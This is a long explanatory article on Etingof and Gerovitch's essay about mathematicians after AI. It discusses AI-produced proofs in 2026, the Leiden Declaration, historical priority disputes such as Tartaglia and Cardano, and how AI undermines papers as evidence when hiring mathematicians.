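# "Mathematics of the Future": Etingof and Gerovitch on mathematicians after AI

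## What does the essay say, and what prompted it?

*Mathematics of the Future*, by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, is an essay on what will become of mathematicians now that artificial intelligence (AI) can do mathematical research. Both work in the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They expect the profession to survive, with mathematicians valued for what they understand and much less for being the first to prove something. The essay appeared in October 2026, after five months in which AI systems had settled several problems that had been open for decades. It is part of a wider debate among mathematicians about credit, jobs and teaching.

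### The authors and the two versions

Etingof works on representation theory and the related subjects of quantum groups and noncommutative algebra, according to MIT's profile page *Pavel Etingof*. Representation theory studies abstract symmetries through their action on vector spaces. Gerovitch is a historian of science who has written mostly on Soviet cybernetics and the Soviet space programme. His first doctoral thesis, completed in Moscow in 1992, was about research programmes in artificial intelligence. In 2010 the two founded PRIMES, an MIT programme in which high-school students do research. Gerovitch directs it and Etingof is its chief research adviser. Their experience with PRIMES probably explains why so much of the essay is about teaching, and why they propose a kind of research group that could work for school students as well as doctoral students.

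*Mathematics of the Future* (2026), by Etingof and Gerovitch, is a 20-page essay dated 5 October 2026, with a few AI-generated cartoons. Their summary of it appeared on 21 October on Proofs and Prompts, a communal blog where mathematicians write about what AI is doing to their work. The blog had started only in August, and by 12 November it had 179 posts, according to the Carnegie Mellon logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) in *The Future of Mathematics*, a set of lecture slides. The summary was part of a series that ran from 19 to 23 October, just before application deadlines, for people who were considering a PhD, doing one or looking for a first research post. In a note at the top of the summary, Etingof and Gerovitch disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of their ideas.

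### Theorems, proofs and careers

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A proof derives the statement from earlier theorems and axioms, the assumptions a subject starts from, and every step must be valid. Until somebody finds a proof, the statement is only a conjecture, however firmly experts believe it, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

Mathematicians usually post a new proof online as a preprint before any referee has examined it. Refereeing can take months, and serious work does sometimes contain errors. Bailey (2026) retells the best-known case in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993, but it contained an error, and he needed the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to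 repair it before the full 129 pages appeared in 1995.

Formalization lets a computer, rather than a person, check a proof. A person or an AI system rewrites the statement and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and the computer confirms that each step follows, down to the axioms. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on open problems. They accept a Lean proof only if it proves exactly the statement they supplied, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes a fresh check by the kernel, Lean's core proof-checking program. A person still has to read the Lean statement and decide whether it means what mathematicians meant by the original, because no computer can certify that. A formal proof can also be correct without explaining anything.

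A mathematician's career depends on proofs. It normally runs from a doctoral thesis, which should contain original results, through one or more fixed-term posts to an assistant professorship, and then to a review that ends in tenure (a permanent post) or departure. Etingof followed this path fairly smoothly, with a PhD from Yale in 1994, an assistant professorship at Harvard the same year, a move to MIT in 1998 and tenure there by 2001. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), the university that pays the salary largely defers to the research community on the value of the work. The community relies on letters of recommendation and papers, and so assumes that a good paper is evidence of a good mathematician, an assumption that came under strain in 2026.

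### What AI did between May and October 2026

In January, Avigad was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. The first result to change many minds came on 20 May, when OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model constructed, for infinitely many n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed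 that δ can be 0.014.

That is a small number, but a fixed exponent eventually exceeds a shrinking one. The method surprised experts more than the size of the gain did. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had thought relevant to the problem. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper. In it, Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry and answered with "a moderated yes".

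On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo the map. Claude found an explicit map in three dimensions for which this fails. Such a counterexample is quick to check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated 20 July, confirms the map in a proof checker other than Lean.

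Mathematicians were then gathering in Philadelphia for their main international congress. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* collected the views of more than 20 of them, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. One exception was Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and was leaving to join OpenAI's safety team. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians now do. Yu Deng, who also received the medal that week, predicted that people would keep supplying new theories and ideas while AI filled in the technical details.

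Results then came faster. On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The advances included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the first construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. An internal model generated the arguments and formalized each one in Lean, and people helped prepare the manuscripts. That summer a research version of Claude also made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the Riemann hypothesis, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted.

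Two larger events followed in September. On the 4th, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was not new, but the company had expected the formalization to take years, and Claude finished it in 11 days with 13 million lines of Lean, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been leading a human effort toward the same goal, congratulated the company in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), and acknowledged in its title that the company had beaten him to it. On the 8th, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), with a proof and a Lean formalization. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity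 in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as massive but also controversial, because a dispute over credit broke out at once. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists warned in a public statement of a "severe misalignment" of AI in mathematics.

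This was the record in front of Etingof and Gerovitch on 5 October. One day later OpenAI released several hundred more manuscripts.

### Thesis, questions and functions

Etingof and Gerovitch argue that AI will push mathematics from an "ownership culture" toward "intellectual agency" without making mathematicians obsolete. In an ownership culture, mathematicians compete to be first, keep lasting credit for their theorems, and use that credit to get jobs and prizes. Intellectual agency is the capacity to understand mathematics, judge it, choose directions in it and explain it, with or without help from machines. They predict that individual credit will lose much of its meaning once AI does most of the hard work, and they recommend that departments hire and train people by talking with them at length instead of treating papers as decisive. In the long text, they write that even if AI stopped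 improving now, mathematicians could not go on working in the old way.

Etingof and Gerovitch ask what mathematicians should do, how to train and evaluate them, and why society will need them. To answer, they start from four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths about the universe, serving as part of human culture and understanding, providing tools for applications, and fostering intellectual development. They expect all four to stay important and look in each for work that still needs a person.

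The first function is the search for truth. Etingof and Gerovitch say that even if AI becomes so strong that human help with proofs hardly matters, somebody will have to formulate questions and decide which come first. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too. Their remaining claim is that the search for truth aims to expand human knowledge and understanding, and does not end with a stock of theorems. That may well be right, but it makes the first function depend on the second.

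Etingof and Gerovitch are most confident about the cultural role of mathematics, which is their main reason why society will need mathematicians at all. They call this role "irreducibly human" because a culture needs people to interpret it and pass it on, even if those people play a secondary part in discovery. A more practical reason is that wider use of mathematics as a tool should create work for mathematicians, notably in AI safety. The role of mathematics in intellectual development is relevant to training. In the short version, Etingof and Gerovitch expect problem solving to decline as professional output but remain essential as an exercise, presumably because a student gains nothing from a machine's solution.

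The essay answers the question of evaluation indirectly, without giving it a function of its own. If society needs people who understand mathematics, a hiring committee has to find out who does. A list of theorems is poor evidence of understanding when nobody can tell how much of each came from AI. Etingof and Gerovitch therefore argue that committees should assess mathematicians, "not the provenance of their theorems".

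### The authors' own caveats

Two footnotes in the long text limit the claims. In one, Etingof and Gerovitch grant that AI does better on some types of problem than others, and that a list of successes leaves out how many attempts failed and how much computing and human guidance the successes needed. Others had made the same complaint. When OpenAI published its ten results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", and they built a test to supply the denominator.

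For that test Bloom picked 68 open problems from the Erdős collection that he curates, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI systems got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and no human help. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none. The score may understate what the models could do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, for instance when Lean's library lacks the background theory. Two such papers would also be a good year's work for most mathematicians. Still, the result fits the footnote better than it fits the essay's opening page, where Etingof and Gerovitch write that a large language model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour. The test result and that claim are compatible if many decent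 results are easier to reach than solutions to Bloom's 68 problems.

In the other footnote, the authors expect change in the profession to lag behind the technology because of high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia. Reported costs vary widely. OpenAI priced the model output behind its ten August results at roughly $2,000, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents some 88 hours, and company representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, as Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported. The authors also count on inertia to preserve teaching posts, which is awkward for the essay because departments that are slow to cut those posts will presumably also be slow to adopt new ways of hiring.

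### The Leiden Declaration

Etingof and Gerovitch think that mathematicians can influence the arrival of AI but are unlikely to stop it or even slow it much. They cite an earlier statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026 (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which starts instead from the view that mathematicians "have a choice about whether and how to adopt" AI in their research, and a responsibility to keep the discipline flourishing. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. Harris (2026), a Columbia University mathematician and one of the sixteen participants who drafted it, recalls in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that they began at the end of the conference week and took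 eight months.

They name five values that they take to be characteristic of mathematical research, and five threats to them.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a statement is true | AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and referees cannot keep up |
| Specific authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness | Models trained on published work often fail to cite it |
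| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack access to it or refuse it |
| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can assess them |
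| Communities of mathematicians build up understanding and judgment, and choose their own directions | Companies draw research toward questions that suit automation |

The third pair fits loosely, since the threat concerns incentives more than checking. The last pair mattered greatly to the drafters. One of them, postdoctoral researcher Karthik Ganapathy, described a "stark imbalance of power" between AI companies and mathematicians in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics*. The recommendations that follow from the five values include disclosing any use of AI tools (as Etingof and Gerovitch did with ChatGPT), keeping credit and responsibility with humans, and setting up public research laboratories independent of industry.

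The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration, although its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, said he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, Gizmodo reported. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed it. More than 130 people had signed by the day of publication and more than 2,100 by 11 June, and the count later passed 2,600. Harris lists the Fields medallists Tao and Peter Scholze among those who endorsed it.

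Timothy Gowers, another medallist, attended the Leiden meeting and did not sign. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers fears the destruction of mathematical culture but sees no practical way to slow the development, and would give credit to those who explain machine results ahead of those who generate them. His view of credit is close to that of Etingof and Gerovitch and conflicts with the second value in the table. The Declaration treats credit for discovery as a foundation of merit in mathematics and aims to protect it. Etingof and Gerovitch call much the same practice ownership culture and think it cannot last.

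## Does mathematics have an "ownership culture"?

Etingof and Gerovitch write in their summary that mathematics relied on ownership culture "for centuries". They say mathematicians enforce their claims to credit through citation and benefit from them through publication lists. They do not argue for this description in the summary, but several other mathematicians wrote about the same habits in 2026, some to condemn them and some to defend the profession. The underlying theory is much older and comes from sociology.

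### From a theorem to a job

A mathematician gains a claim to a theorem by proving it first. The preprint's date usually settles priority if a rival posts the same result a month later. From then on, anyone who uses the theorem has to cite the paper. Referees ask for missing citations, and colleagues regard a deliberate omission as misconduct, so the claim lasts as long as people use the result.

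The paper also becomes a line in its author's publication list, which hiring committees read alongside letters of recommendation. Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, jokes in a footnote to *Only Anatevka* that committees compute an Lᵖ norm of a candidate's papers for some large p. If the papers have strengths s₁, …, sₙ, this norm is (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)^(1/p). For p = 1 it is the plain sum, which Sussman thinks is closer to the practice in theoretical physics. As p grows, the strongest paper increasingly dominates. Ten papers of strength 1 score 10 when p = 1 but only about 1.26 when p = 10, while a single paper of strength 2 scores 2 in both cases. If the joke is anywhere near the truth, one outstanding theorem can outweigh a decade of solid ones, and a mathematician who reaches that theorem second loses a great deal.

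Success then leads to more success. The topologist and 1982 Fields medalist William Thurston observed in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that when a mid-ranking mathematician proves a theorem that others recognize as significant, their status rises at once and they often become much more productive. This is partly because they gain confidence and attention from colleagues. But a breakthrough usually also contains a new way of thinking, which its discoverer can apply to other problems.

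Owning a theorem in this sense confers no legal right to it. Copyright covers the wording of a paper, and patent offices generally refuse to protect mathematical truths, so anyone may use a published theorem without permission or payment. Ownership also differs from authorship, since a textbook author writes out hundreds of proofs without claiming to have discovered them. A mathematician can also give up all credit for an argument and still be responsible for repairing its errors, although the Leiden Declaration joins credit and responsibility in a single value.

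### Merton on priority

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists fight so often and so bitterly over who made a discovery first. Such disputes occurred throughout three centuries of modern science, and Newton alone had several. Merton rejected vanity as the explanation because many of those who fought were otherwise modest, and friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often fought harder than the discoverers.

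Merton traced priority disputes to science as an institution. Its purpose is to extend knowledge, so it values originality above almost everything else and rewards it with recognition. Scientists who publish a discovery let others use it freely and keep only the right to be recognized as its source. An attack on priority therefore threatens the only thing they still hold, and onlookers join in because they think somebody has broken a rule. Merton also described an opposing norm of humility. Darwin, for example, was ashamed of wanting credit for natural selection when he learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had arrived at it independently.

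Merton's theory supports most of what Etingof and Gerovitch say about ownership but casts doubt on one part. They remark that "clashing egos" have caused much conflict, and that mathematics may be better off once egos are no longer tied to owning results. If Merton was right, large egos are mostly a product of the reward system, and they will stay tied to ownership while jobs depend on priority. That is a reason to change how departments hire, which Etingof and Gerovitch also want, but it gives little reason to expect the change to happen by itself.

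### The cubic duels

In sixteenth-century Italy, a mathematician could win a position by solving equations in public. Contestants set each other problems. Winners attracted pupils and invitations to lecture in other cities, while losers could be left with no pupils. A method that rivals lacked was therefore more useful if kept secret. Scipione del Ferro, a lecturer at Bologna, found a rule for cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive, and never published it. His pupil Antonio Maria Fior learned the rule and used it to challenge Niccolò Tartaglia.

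MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* assembles what the participants said, mainly in Tartaglia's telling, which naturally favours Tartaglia. Each man deposited thirty sealed problems with a notary, and they allowed forty or fifty days for the solutions. Fior's problems looked varied. One asked for a number that gives 6 when its cube root is added to it. Another concerned a man who sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and whose profit is the cube root of what he paid, and a third a broken tree 12 braccia high whose standing part is the cube root of the part cut off. Call the cube root x in each, and they become x³ + x = 6, x³ + x = 500 and x³ + x = 12. In modern notation, a single rule solves them all:

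x = ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) + q/2) − ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) − q/2).

For the first problem this gives about 1.634. Tartaglia found the rule eight days before the deadline (on 12 February 1535, according to the Mathematical Association of America) and said he then solved all thirty problems within two hours. His own thirty problems were all of different kinds because he wanted to show that he did not depend on a few secrets, though he added that he had kept those secrets to himself "for greater safety".

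Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, asked for the rule in 1539 and offered to print it under Tartaglia's name. Tartaglia said he would publish it in his own work. He would not even share the thirty problems with their solutions, because a single worked case would reveal the method. He gave in that March after Cardano swore on the Gospel never to publish the rule, and delivered it as a poem. A few years later, Cardano saw del Ferro's earlier solution in a notebook in Bologna. According to De Angelis, a mathematician at Xavier University of Louisiana, Cardano then no longer felt bound by his oath. He published the rule in his *Ars Magna* of 1545 and named both del Ferro and Tartaglia as discoverers. The quarrel that followed ended in 1548 with a public debate in a Milan church between Tartaglia and Cardano's pupil Lodovico Ferrari.

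Tartaglia's concern about whose book the rule appeared in looks modern, as does Cardano's defence that somebody else had an earlier claim. But the duellists profited from controlling a method, and publication ended that control, whereas a mathematician today profits only by publishing. Tartaglia owned his rule much as a firm owns a trade secret, which is a more literal kind of ownership than the one Etingof and Gerovitch have in mind.

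Mathematicians did not always value theorems most, either. For much of history, as Windows on Theory points out, they concentrated on calculation and solving problems and cared less about rigour, and people remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi as much for organizing known results as for discovering new ones. Patrons, teaching or another profession paid for most of the work until royal academies and research universities began paying for pure research, from the seventeenth century onward. "For centuries" therefore fairly describes rivalry over credit, but it is too long for the full chain that leads through citations and publication lists to a salaried post. That chain needs journals and research universities, and is probably not much older than the nineteenth century.

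### What mathematicians reward

The harshest account of present-day mathematics comes from Marcus Zibrowius, a professor at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. *Disgusted by AI?* (Zibrowius, 2026) calls the idea that mathematicians mainly value shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". Mathematicians may be applauded for explaining a proof, but they can get a job by being the first to complete one. Zibrowius suggests that few people have ever written a grant proposal promising a more digestible proof of a known theorem, and that a mathematician is more likely to lie awake over a rival who is about to reach "their" result than over a colleague who cannot follow their arguments.

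Zibrowius adds two anecdotes. An eminent mathematician admitted over lunch to having worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had supplied, because anyone who asked the model the same question would get the same answer. At a panel discussion at Stanford in 2012, a younger member of the audience asked how mathematics could become more like music, where performers are valued as much as composers. The 2012 question is the better evidence because it shows that the complaint predates these AI models. Zibrowius is less convincing in reading the Leiden Declaration's principle of attribution as merely restating that being first is all that matters. The drafters also wanted somebody to answer for the correctness of each result, and that duty applies equally to an author who came second.

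Sussman makes a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss. Mathematicians say they value understanding, but nobody can reward it directly, so they reward something they can observe, research papers in prestigious journals. Sussman accepts that hiring committees need an objective measure, but the problem is that publishing papers is not the same as advancing understanding. A September 2026 petition illustrates this difference. It warned that when an AI system proves a result first, people working on the same result may be "forced to abruptly abort" their projects, even if their approach might have brought further insight.

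Sussman asks who would force mathematicians to stop. AI companies have no authority over what mathematicians work on. Of three researchers Sussman imagines in this position, Buckmaster and Córdoba have tenure and Martínez-Zoroa is on the way to it. If they would stop merely because they could no longer be first, then the profession had been rewarding priority all along. This answer is a little too easy, because people without a secure post really might have to stop. But they would be forced to by the judgment of other mathematicians on hiring committees, which is Sussman's point. Refereeing, simplification, exposition, teaching and the formalization of proofs all serve understanding, but in Sussman's view the profession treats them as second-class work.

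Exposition has long had a low reputation. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy called it work for "second-rate minds". David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, thinks the attitude survives as an unwritten "honor code". In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he writes that mathematicians complain privately about the obsession with priority, but in public still treat theorems as the only official measure of achievement. Definitions get no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems.

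Bessis gives two examples from his own career. In the first, he won lasting status by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his field, but he considers two definitions in an unpublished preprint a greater achievement. One of them made the proof possible. In the second, he announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of his last invited conference talk, hoping that some young mathematician would write it up and build a theory around it. Nobody did, and he came to think that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's reason to prove it.

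He thinks the code had merit. It made careers less arbitrary and helped guard against nepotism, because a theorem is either proved or not. It also used to reward new concepts, since solving a hard conjecture almost always required them and the person who got the credit had usually invented them. Whether that still holds when a machine can supply the proof is part of the debate about credit after AI.

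One reader of the essay, a mathematics professor with a strong interest in teaching, did not recognize the honor code. The mathematicians this reader meets, some of them very good, seem to care more about what a colleague brings to the community. The reader suggested that people who are not trying to settle famous conjectures may feel less of the pressure. If so, ownership culture would be strongest at the research universities with the most prestigious jobs, and weaker in the many departments that mainly teach.

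### Attribution, errors and open sharing

Tasmin, who was angry about OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, gives the fullest defence of the existing culture in *Mathematicians need to act*. Tasmin calls mathematical work "carefully-attributed collective property". On joint papers, mathematicians list names alphabetically, whereas many sciences order them by contribution. Some mathematicians who find a completely original proof post it as an expository note or call it "folklore", meaning common knowledge without a known source, because they feel that its techniques already belonged to everyone.

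Tasmin, who works on percolation theory, also describes a strong norm of admitting mistakes. When two people disagree about whether a statement is true, only one of them can be right, and Tasmin has seen someone argue for an hour and then concede as soon as they heard a valid argument. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers and are expected to repair or retract a faulty proof. Unlike the Italian duellists, they teach their techniques to others, and they post preprints that anyone can read for free.

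Most of these customs are compatible with competition for priority. Alphabetical order prevents quarrels within a team but does nothing about a race between two teams. Careful attribution preserves claims to credit, and open preprints share knowledge but also record when a claim was made. The folklore custom is an exception, because an author gives away credit that nobody else had asked for. Tasmin reports another exception from personal experience. Tasmin had a promising strategy for a proof and would not have feared telling another person about it, partly because writing it up would take that person three to six months, and partly because mathematicians would think it in poor taste to do so, especially if it hurt a junior colleague. Zibrowius, by contrast, describes mathematicians kept awake by rivals. Both accounts can be true if manners restrain competition without removing it, and Tasmin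 does list professional competition and career prestige among the reasons people do mathematics.

### Thurston and the two fields

Bessis, Sussman and Tasmin all appeal to Thurston. He wrote the 1994 essay in reply to the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn, who had called for a clear separation between speculative mathematics and proved results. They described credit for theorems as a common currency among mathematicians. Thurston thought that they had started from the wrong question, because asking how mathematicians prove theorems assumes that progress consists of theorems. He asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

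His first example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof, which used a very large computer calculation, caused controversy. Thurston believed that few people seriously doubted the result, but that they wanted an explanation they could understand. He compared mathematicians to a soccer team, in which one or two players score but nobody concludes that the others wasted their effort. A group of mathematicians often advances with a shared set of ideas, and one member or another will almost inevitably prove some of the theorems along the way. Even if one person could prove them all, the theorems would be wasted unless others learned them. For these reasons, he thought the emphasis on "theorem-credits" slowed mathematics down.

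Thurston then described how credit had affected two subjects he worked in. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years people began to leave the field. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. He did not think the field had run out of good questions. His papers were hard to read without background that he had not explained. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand things for themselves and, in a system driven by credit, needed theorems of their own.

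Thurston behaved differently with three-dimensional manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary space near each point. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class known as Haken manifolds. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in papers posted in 2002 and 2003. Thurston put most of his effort into explaining the background, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. He was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove, which left others room to earn credit, and the subject flourished.

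The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on Thurston's memory alone, the two fields differed in other ways, and he had a personal interest in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Jaffe and Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a grand insight with insufficient proof, which readers often forget. Thurston admitted that he did not need more credit. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn granted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but they thought he had avoided their main concern, honesty about what a published paper actually proves.

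In *As Thurston Says*, Hanna and Larvor criticize the habit of drawing general conclusions about mathematics from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians. They review empirical studies that found mathematicians' opinions about their own practice to be diverse and unstable. Their warning applies to Hardy's remark, to Thurston's essay, and to Zibrowius and Tasmin, who each describe what "we" value and reach opposite answers. Evidence about conduct, such as who gets jobs and which projects people abandon, deserves more weight than the values either of them professes.

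### In what sense do mathematicians own theorems?

Thurston's evidence about how mathematicians behave supports Etingof and Gerovitch, though his ideal of mathematics does not. It also shows that the word "ownership" fits better than Merton's theory would suggest. For Merton, a discoverer who publishes keeps only recognition, and everyone else is free to use the result. But when credit is the main reward, a claim to it can deter others from working in the same area. Mathematicians left foliations though no one had barred them, and nobody wrote up the theorem on Bessis's slide though anyone could have.

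The word "ownership" fits less well for the large part of mathematical life in which nobody claims a result as their own: refereeing, teaching, seminars, and months spent learning what others have done. Etingof and Gerovitch want more of this work and treat much of it as part of the future culture. Mathematicians have always done it, though usually for less reward, so Etingof and Gerovitch are partly proposing to reward existing habits better.

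Etingof and Gerovitch also discuss the conflict the old system caused but say little about its benefits. Bessis credits it with protecting candidates from favouritism, which any replacement based on personal judgment would have to prevent in another way. Recognition for being first also gives people a reason to publish what they know. Tartaglia, who had more to gain from secrecy, kept his rule secret for four years and revealed it only in exchange for an oath.

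## Does AI make credit for theorems lose its meaning?

Recognition for being first gives mathematicians a reason to publish, but Etingof and Gerovitch doubt that it can survive AI. Individual credit "loses much of its meaning", Etingof and Gerovitch write, if large language models (LLMs) do most of the heavy lifting. LLMs are AI systems trained on text, and current ones can write and check mathematical arguments. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

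1. LLMs do most of the work of finding proofs.
2. Mathematicians deserve credit only for their own work, and credit tells others something about them only if it reflects that work.
3. Jobs, promotions and prizes depend on credit for theorems.
4. Departments therefore need another basis for evaluating mathematicians.

Most mathematicians would agree that careers depend on credit. It is less certain that LLMs do most of the work, and Etingof and Gerovitch only consider what follows if they do.

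### Where the condition holds

It holds for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which AI agents found, although people steered the search. OpenAI researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When other agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

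On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems (Hadari and Koberda, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified it the next day.

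The condition did not hold for most of the problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, but the companies behind the famous successes could spend far more on a problem than the test allowed. Nobody has measured how much of the work LLMs now do for ordinary papers, and mathematicians' disclosures are often too vague to show it.

### Reward, evidence and responsibility

Credit in mathematics rewards people for their work, gives hiring committees evidence of ability, and identifies who must answer for a result's correctness. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a notice from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) about the Leiden Declaration, raises separate questions about who is responsible if an AI proof contains errors and who gets the credit if it is correct.

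Credit for theorems is still a reward when mathematicians use AI, but it encourages different things. A mathematician who gets a proof from an LLM may still have chosen the question, checked the answer and explained it, which other mathematicians have reason to encourage. But if the strongest model usually produces the first proof, credit for being first also rewards access to that model. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model that outsiders could not use, and the European Mathematical Society called this lack of access a major problem for open science in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

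Responsibility matters more than before, because an LLM cannot retract a faulty paper or otherwise answer for it. Checking a proof in Lean meets part of that responsibility. Mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof largely because its Lean code compiles, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, complained that the 166-page manuscript does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Someone still has to explain that and make sure that the paper cites the right people, since compiling the proof does neither, and the paper names only OpenAI as its author.

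The evidence suffers most.

### What a finished paper still proves

In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Thomas Koberda (2026), a mathematician at the University of Virginia, argues that readers can no longer reasonably take a sophisticated paper as a sign of sophisticated human work, because a finished paper does not show how its author produced it. This doubt applies even to an author who used no AI. It would also remain if AI stopped improving today, since existing systems can already do enough of the work to raise it.

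An example with invented numbers shows how LLMs can hurt an honest author. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 job applicants are strong researchers. Before LLMs, half of the strong applicants and 2% of the others have an outstanding paper, which makes 100 strong applicants and 16 others. A committee that sees such a paper can be about 86% confident that its author is strong. Now suppose that, with LLMs, 60% of the strong applicants and 40% of the others have one, which makes 120 strong applicants and 320 others. The committee's confidence falls to about 27%, not much above the 20% it would have without reading anything. An applicant who spent three years on a paper without AI gets the same 27%, because the committee cannot tell that paper from the others.

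Koberda considers it desirable to have rules that require authors to disclose their use of AI, like those in the Leiden Declaration, but does not think they can restore the old inference. One reason is surely that a committee has no good way to check an applicant's claim to have used no AI, and an applicant who would benefit from that claim has a motive to lie.

Koberda's argument is stronger than the one Etingof and Gerovitch give in their summary, because it holds even if LLMs don't do most of the work in most papers, as long as they could have done it in any paper a committee might read. But its conclusion is narrower. The applicant who worked alone for three years deserves as much credit as ever but can no longer show it. Etingof and Gerovitch's phrase about lost meaning covers both what a mathematician deserves and what others can infer, and Koberda's argument applies only to the second.

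### Two identical papers

Late in September 2026, a journal asked either Koberda or Asaf Hadari, a mathematician at the University of Hawaiʻi, for a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had generated all of it. In a note at the end, the author disclosed preparing the paper with the help of AI, which could have meant almost anything. The reader felt that the paper should meet different standards from one written without AI a year earlier, though he did not suspect plagiarism, doubt the results or object to AI in research.

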